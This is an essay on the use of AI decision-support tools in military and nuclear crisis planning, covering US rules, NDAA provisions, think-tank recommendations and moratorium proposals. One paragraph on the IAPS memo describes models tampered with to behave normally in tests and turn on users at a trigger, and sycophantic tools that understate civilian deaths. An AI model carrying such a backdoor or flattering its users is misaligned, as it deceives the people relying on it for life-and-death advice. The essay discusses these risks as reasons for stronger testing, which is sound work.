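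Critics also say that waiting looks weak. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told Kennedy that the blockade was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". Kennedy shared some of this worry because he thought Khrushchev doubted his resolve. He removed a call for a summit from his speech of 22 October to show determination before he bargained. A blockade suited him because it was a visible use of force that he could still stop. But a pause chosen to look tough tends to be more dangerous than a quiet one. During the blockade, the Navy dropped depth charges, which a letter to Khrushchev would not have involved, although Kennedy believed that words alone would have failed.

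Fear of losing allies pulled Kennedy's advisers in opposite directions. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, warned that the United States would lose all its friends in Latin America if the missiles stayed. McNamara expected a blockade to cause less trouble with allies than any other military action. According to The New York Review of Books, the administration vastly exaggerated the danger of disappointing its allies, and the British ambassador thought very few people abroad would consider an air attack justified. A staff can ask allies for their views instead of guessing, and Rusk wanted to delay the blockade until Monday for that purpose. Worry about allies can therefore be a reason to find a few more days.

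### Does the faster side win?

Armed forces buy AI largely for speed. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said in 2023 that it could help "accelerate the speed of commanders' decisions" (quoted in War Room, 2024). The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision Based Artificial Intelligence* observes that this kind of competition rewards whoever can decide at computational speed, although people remain responsible for the result. If that is true of every decision, a government that takes time to deliberate will lose to a faster one.

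Delay is dangerous in some military decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Even that short a delay could put American forces at a disadvantage against an opponent without such a rule, and the proposal exempts defences against incoming rockets and lets commanders waive the wait. But five seconds that determine whether a missile hits a ship may make no difference to a decision about whether to begin a war. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States took six days to choose its first public move, and Kennedy judged that it was better off than if it had acted on the first day. A government can speed up its staff work without committing itself to action any sooner.

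Another objection is that AI speeds up both sides, so the time gained disappears. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, warned in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that military AI may leave less time for decisions, and that an opaque recommendation can bias a leader towards acting.

Suppose an opponent will make its next move in 24 hours and a staff needs 18 hours to prepare options, which leaves the leader six hours to think. An AI tool cuts the staff work to two hours, so the leader now has 22. Then the opponent buys a similar tool and moves after eight hours. The leader is back to six hours, and people have had less time to check the plan.

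This is a strong argument against expecting faster software to buy time by itself, but it is weaker against pauses that don't depend on how quickly either staff works. A tanker still takes days to cross an ocean, and a sixteen-day fuel supply still lasts sixteen days, however fast the rival's computers are. An agreement between two governments to hold their forces in place for 72 hours also gives them that time, provided each can see that the other is complying.

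## What do current rules require, and what do critics want instead?

The United States regulates weapons that choose their own targets much more closely than software that advises a commander. The main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department last revised it in 2023.

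### A directive about weapons

Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected. Both must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." In *The NDAA*, a legal commentary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain that a person can meet this standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

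Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement for an "urgent military need". The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, one of the annual laws that set US military policy, requires the department to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days.

The directive requires no such approval for planning tools. It doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They think such tools have escaped scrutiny because officials assume that software that only advises leaves human judgement intact. The experiments on automation bias are a good reason to doubt that assumption.

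The directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the department doesn't appear to have published a new version. In a June letter, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, including cases that begin with a tool's targeting recommendation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, arguing that the software-run chain from detection to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

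Either change would bring more software under the rules, but only software tied to a strike. A tool that advises a president to blockade an island doesn't recommend a target, so the rules might still not cover it.

One clause of the memorandum does help with strategic advice. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from quietly rewriting the hidden instructions that make a tool cautious or aggressive. But approval is useful only if somebody retests the tool first, and the memorandum also calls for national security staff to have the most advanced models "without delay". It ordered standard testing methods within 120 days, a deadline that would have fallen in early October.

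### Testing the models

Congress has ordered tests that could apply to planning tools. Section 1533 of the 2026 act sets up a Pentagon team, led by the chief digital and AI officer, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. It is due in June 2027, and the department must use it to assess all its major AI systems by January 2028.

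Basumallik and colleagues worry that this is too slow, because companies release new frontier models many times a year. The Pentagon replaced the model in Maven within months in 2026, so an assessment in 2028 could easily describe a model users no longer have.

Critics also point to a gap in the definition of a major system, which requires at least 500 users a year within the department. Maven qualifies with more than 100,000, but a tool for thirty officers who write the plan for a war over Taiwan wouldn't, even though its mistakes could do far more harm than a popular chatbot's. The act requires the team to set the level of assessment by "ultimate use case-based risk", but it doesn't define the term. A tool that summarises reports could therefore be rated low risk even if its summaries go to the people who advise on nuclear use.

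Section 1535 of the act also creates a committee of senior officials to prepare the department for advanced AI. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027 and, according to Basumallik and colleagues' summary, must include a strategy with guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making". The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. By the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that it existed, though the law doesn't require the department to announce it.

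Because so many terms are undefined, a lot depends on what the department's leaders want. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials who follow it will probably interpret vague requirements in the way that delays them least.

### The 2027 act

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 wasn't yet law in early December 2026. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released text negotiated from its own June draft and the bill the House passed in July. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers had released versions that day. The research provisions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include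 a pilot programme on automated data security for AI systems, which would protect a tool's data but not test its advice.

The Senate committee's June draft contained much broader rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it largely followed the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill would require a review before development and another before use for autonomous weapons and any "artificial intelligence capability".

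The second phrase seems to cover planning tools, but the bill never defines it and exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A Pentagon lawyer could plausibly argue either way. The review also fits weapons better than advisory tools. Reviewers check whether a system completes its "engagements" within the intended time and area and accounts for risks to "nontargets". Neither check would reveal that a tool is badly calibrated or recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five.

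Under the bill, a successful review would be valid for three years and would also cover any "substantially similar variant". A supplier might claim that a new or smaller version of a language model qualifies, although the small and large Llama models in CSIS's 2025 benchmark produced very different advice.

The committee's draft also includes a register of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be very useful for planning tools if staffs also recorded faulty forecasts that a critic caught before anyone acted on them. Testing would fall to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

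The House's draft was less detailed. It gave the department a year to update its policy and required procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that any detailed rules should expire after a year or two, so that Congress has to revisit them as the technology changes. An expiry date could be even more useful for rules about advice than for rules about weapons, because there is so little evidence yet on what works.

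### Comparing the rules with the four safeguards

Stating uncertainty is the safeguard closest to being required. Directive 203 already requires intelligence analysts to state likelihoods and confidence, and the Pentagon team could add scored forecasts to the performance standards in its assessment framework without a new law. But Congress set no minimum performance, so the team could also leave calibration out.

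No rule requires anyone to estimate the probabilities of an adversary's possible reactions to a plan, although staffs do play the enemy when they wargame it. The Coons-Reed bill requires tests under "possible adversary actions", but these check whether the tool works while an enemy jams, deceives or hacks it. A tool could pass them and still be unable to predict whether China would answer a strike on Hainan with conventional or nuclear missiles.

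Military guidance on red teams that review plans isn't binding, but Congress has given some legal protection to cyber red teams. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, Section 1507 of the 2026 act stops the secretary of defense from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing. Those teams can test whether a hacker could change the fuel figures in a planning tool, but they don't assess whether a plan based on correct figures makes sense.

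None of these rules requires options that give leaders more time. The closest provision in the Coons-Reed bill requires that operators be able to "disengage or deactivate" a system that misbehaves, but switching off the software wouldn't give a president another two days before an ultimatum runs out.

### Rules in other countries

British and NATO rules cover more than the American directive. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024, applies to defence AI in general, including software that only advises, and requires "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The Cove, an Australian Army website that compares these standards, notes that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in talks on autonomous weapons in September 2025. These phrases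 establish who is responsible for a decision but don't set a standard for the quality of the advice behind it.

In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China asked states to keep weapon systems under human control and not to use AI to pursue absolute military superiority. The paper sets no test for advisory software.

The main international forum is REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles that included testing, risk assessment and training, but the United States and China did not. In *Responsible by Design*, published in September 2025, a related Global Commission calls on governments to build responsibility into military AI from the first design onwards and to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. This approach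 would in principle cover planning tools, but governments would still have to write the standards.

### What a pledge of human control leaves out

At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France made a joint commitment in 2022, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's draft would make it illegal for the Pentagon to use AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

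These pledges are useful because they rule out a machine launching weapons on its own, but a leader can keep one and still act on bad advice. In Tao's experiment, a person made every decision to launch on a false warning, so none of those launches would have broken a pledge of human control.

The 2022 commitment is worded better than most because it covers actions critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision, and "informing" could include the work of a decision-support system. Yet it commits governments only to human control and involvement, and an analyst who reads a model's forecast and passes it on is involved. The word "involvement" would mean more if governments said what the analyst has to do, such as trace the main claims to their sources and record a separate estimate.

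American policy on human involvement in nuclear decisions has become less specific. The Biden administration's framework for AI in national security, which accompanied National Security Memorandum 25 in 2024, barred agencies from removing the human from actions critical to informing a president's nuclear decision. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance". It promises to protect the chain of command and orders a classified annex, so a similar rule may exist in secret, but it wouldn't reassure foreign governments because they couldn't read it.

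### What IAPS and CSET recommend

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. Operators would review every AI-generated target at each stage, lawyers would review the tools as a "means or method of warfare", and the software would keep a readable record of its reasoning.

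Naming one person gives that person a strong reason to check the tool's work, but it can also produce a scapegoat if they had ten minutes and no access to the evidence. The rule would need rewriting for strategy, because there is no single "engagement" when a tool predicts for a cabinet that a rival will back down. A ministry could instead require a named official to sign the estimate of retaliation and state what it rests on. Legal review has a similar limit, because a blockade that a lawyer finds lawful can still start a war.

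The memo also recommends more money for testing, including simulations with time pressure and a risk of escalation. One reason is that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in every test and works against its users only when a particular trigger appears. Research suggests that such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, so passing a test before purchase isn't enough. Other tests would look for sycophancy, such as understating likely civilian deaths because a higher figure would complicate the mission.

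The remaining recommendations cover purchasing standards and training. Suppliers would have to provide systems that resist manipulation, follow their users' intent and give a faithful account of their reasoning. The last requirement is hard to enforce because a persuasive explanation may not match how the model reached its answer. Operators, commanders and technical staff would learn how these systems fail. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues suggests that training should include planted errors as well as lessons about them.

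CSET's companion report to *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* similarly recommends that commanders have clear limits on what a tool is for, trained users, and safeguards against biased data and automation bias. The limit on scope is a useful addition to the IAPS list because it would stop staff from asking a tool tested on ammunition supply whether an enemy will surrender.

Both lists cover the software and its operators but largely leave out the four safeguards. The invented example in the IAPS memo shows confidence levels beside each target, but no recommendation requires a tool to state probabilities or anyone to score them. CSET does better here because Probasco and colleagues want displays to show the record behind a prediction. Neither list requires a separate forecast of how the adversary would react to each course of action. In the IAPS memo, "red-teaming" means attacking the model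 or the system, not having outsiders criticize a plan.

Options that would give officers more time are also missing. In the memo's own example, intelligence indicates that a target is about to move, so an analyst asks the tool for new strike options that use only aircraft already in the area. The tool proposes a weapon with a larger blast and gives a new estimate of the harm to civilians. The officers then weigh that harm against the risk that the target escapes. They might have preferred to follow the target until an aircraft with a smaller weapon arrived, but nobody asks for that option and the tool doesn't offer it.

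### A moratorium on nuclear advice

Some critics think safeguards are the wrong remedy for the most dangerous uses. A moratorium would keep language models out of nuclear decision-support until someone shows that they improve decisions. Lamparth's proposed treaty would postpone a much wider range of military uses. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 2 June 2026 to ban AI in the targeting of nuclear weapons, but the Senate committee's draft left out the ban.

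The argument for a moratorium is that developers can't learn from the models' mistakes in nuclear advice. They can improve a supply forecast by comparing it with what happened, but they have no nuclear wars to learn from. The models' nuclear advice is also unstable. Leaders managed nuclear crises for decades without language models, so they would give up little of what they now have by waiting a few more years.

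Peters's case for using AI to predict adversaries is a weak argument against a moratorium, because nobody has shown that AI predicts them better than people do. A better argument is that a moratorium could also remove useful criticism, such as a model pointing out an overlooked way for both sides to back down. A moratorium could exempt models that only raise objections to a human plan, although even an objection can push a frightened leader towards attack.

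It is also hard to say where nuclear decision-support begins. A tool not labelled "nuclear" may summarise intercepts for an ordinary intelligence report, which an adviser then quotes to the president in a nuclear crisis. An official without an approved tool might also ask a general chatbot, as anyone with access to GenAI.mil easily could. The rule would therefore have to apply to the text, whichever tool produced it, for instance by requiring a label on every AI-written passage in a nuclear briefing.

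Other governments couldn't verify that a country was complying with a moratorium. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a model is a file that fits on a few computers inside a secret headquarters, and no government would let a rival search there. A treaty would therefore be weak, but it would still have some value because an official who knew of a violation could report it.

The objection matters less if a country acts alone. If a rival keeps using models for nuclear advice, the country that abstains is worse off only if those models improve the rival's decisions. Nobody has shown that they do, and the models may make those decisions worse. The danger from the rival's mistakes would remain, but buying the same kind of tool wouldn't reduce it.

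A moratorium needs a condition for ending it, or it becomes a permanent ban, which nobody has argued for. Officers could be tested in simulated crises with both true and false warnings, half of the officers with the tool and half without. The government would lift the moratorium if the officers with the tool did clearly better on both kinds of warning. Any new model would have to pass the same test. The test would show only how people behave in simulations, however, and some supporters of a moratorium may reasonably decide that no simulation is good enough.

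### Low stakes or enough time

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, proposes a more selective rule that would allow AI in tasks where a mistake would do little harm or where people have enough time to find it. Drafting a routine supply order meets the first condition. Reviewing a war plan in peacetime meets the second, because officers can spend months on it. Advising on whether to launch within ten minutes of a warning meets neither.

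This is easy to explain to a commander, and it matches what many supporters of military AI already want to do first. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), welcomes a provision that starts with AI for logistics in two exercises and then requires the commanders to report to Congress. ARI considers logistics a lower-risk, high-reward use.

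But the stakes of a task depend on who uses the result. The outdated estimate of an island's fuel stocks in the red-team example could lead a government to send warships into a confrontation a week early, even though estimating fuel stocks sounds like low-stakes logistics. A staff would have to rate the task again whenever someone uses its output in a more serious decision.

Having enough time doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the work either. American planners kept false assumptions about Afghanistan in their plans for years, although a red team had disputed them. Even when planning is slow, the final decision may be rushed. A staff may spend a winter writing a contingency plan with AI help, and a president may then have an hour to approve it. Lin's rule works best if "enough time" means that a named person has used the time to check and has recorded what they found.

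Box-ticking is a particular risk because the department that wants the tool would also rate the task. Few officials will describe their own project as high-stakes and rushed. An outside office could rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing the first ratings, and a large disagreement would show that the ratings mean little. Raters with security clearances could do this for classified tasks.

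A rival that ignores Lin's criteria might gain an advantage in fast tactical work, where saving a few minutes with AI can matter, but it gains much less in strategy. A government with three days to decide how to respond to the seizure of an island can use AI to prepare and still stay within the criteria, whatever software the other side uses.

### Adoption with safeguards

The IAPS memo, CSET, the Senate committee and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) all accept that armed forces will use these tools and try to make the use safer. The Center's paper asked Congress in October to put robust guardrails in the 2027 act. Their shared position is realistic because the tools are already widely used. It would also let governments collect evidence that a moratorium would delay.

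Its weakness is that a staff can follow every procedure without thinking. An officer can enter 50% as a first estimate, name the usual two enemy reactions, and ask a friendly colleague to be the red team. Basumallik and colleagues fear the same problem with the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI, whose busy members could hand the work to subordinates and produce a report that meets the deadline but avoids the hard questions.

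Measuring results is the best protection against faked compliance. An inspector can plant a serious error in an exercise and see whether anyone finds it, score the staff's forecasts, and count the plans that changed after a critique. A staff can fake a form much more easily than a record of 200 scored forecasts. These inspections require money and skilled people, so the proposed cut to the Pentagon's test office would do more damage than a vague phrase in the law.

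The department can classify the prompts, forecasts and failures, which makes outside scrutiny difficult, but it can still share them with Congress. Section 1533 already requires a briefing to the defence committees within 30 days of each major milestone, and waiver notices for autonomous weapons must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. Congress could ask for a similar notice when the department puts a new model into a planning tool. The public part could give the number of scored forecasts and the date of the last test without revealing what the forecasts were about.

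Foreign governments couldn't confirm any of this, but most of the safeguards would work without that confirmation. A country benefits from knowing that its tool is overconfident, even if its rival never checks. Writing down a probability also takes very little time.

Time-buying options are the exception, because some of them need the other side's cooperation. An agreement about what forces do is much easier to verify than one about what planning software recommends. Satellites can show whether ships have stayed in port for an agreed 72 hours, for example, but two governments can't inspect each other's software.
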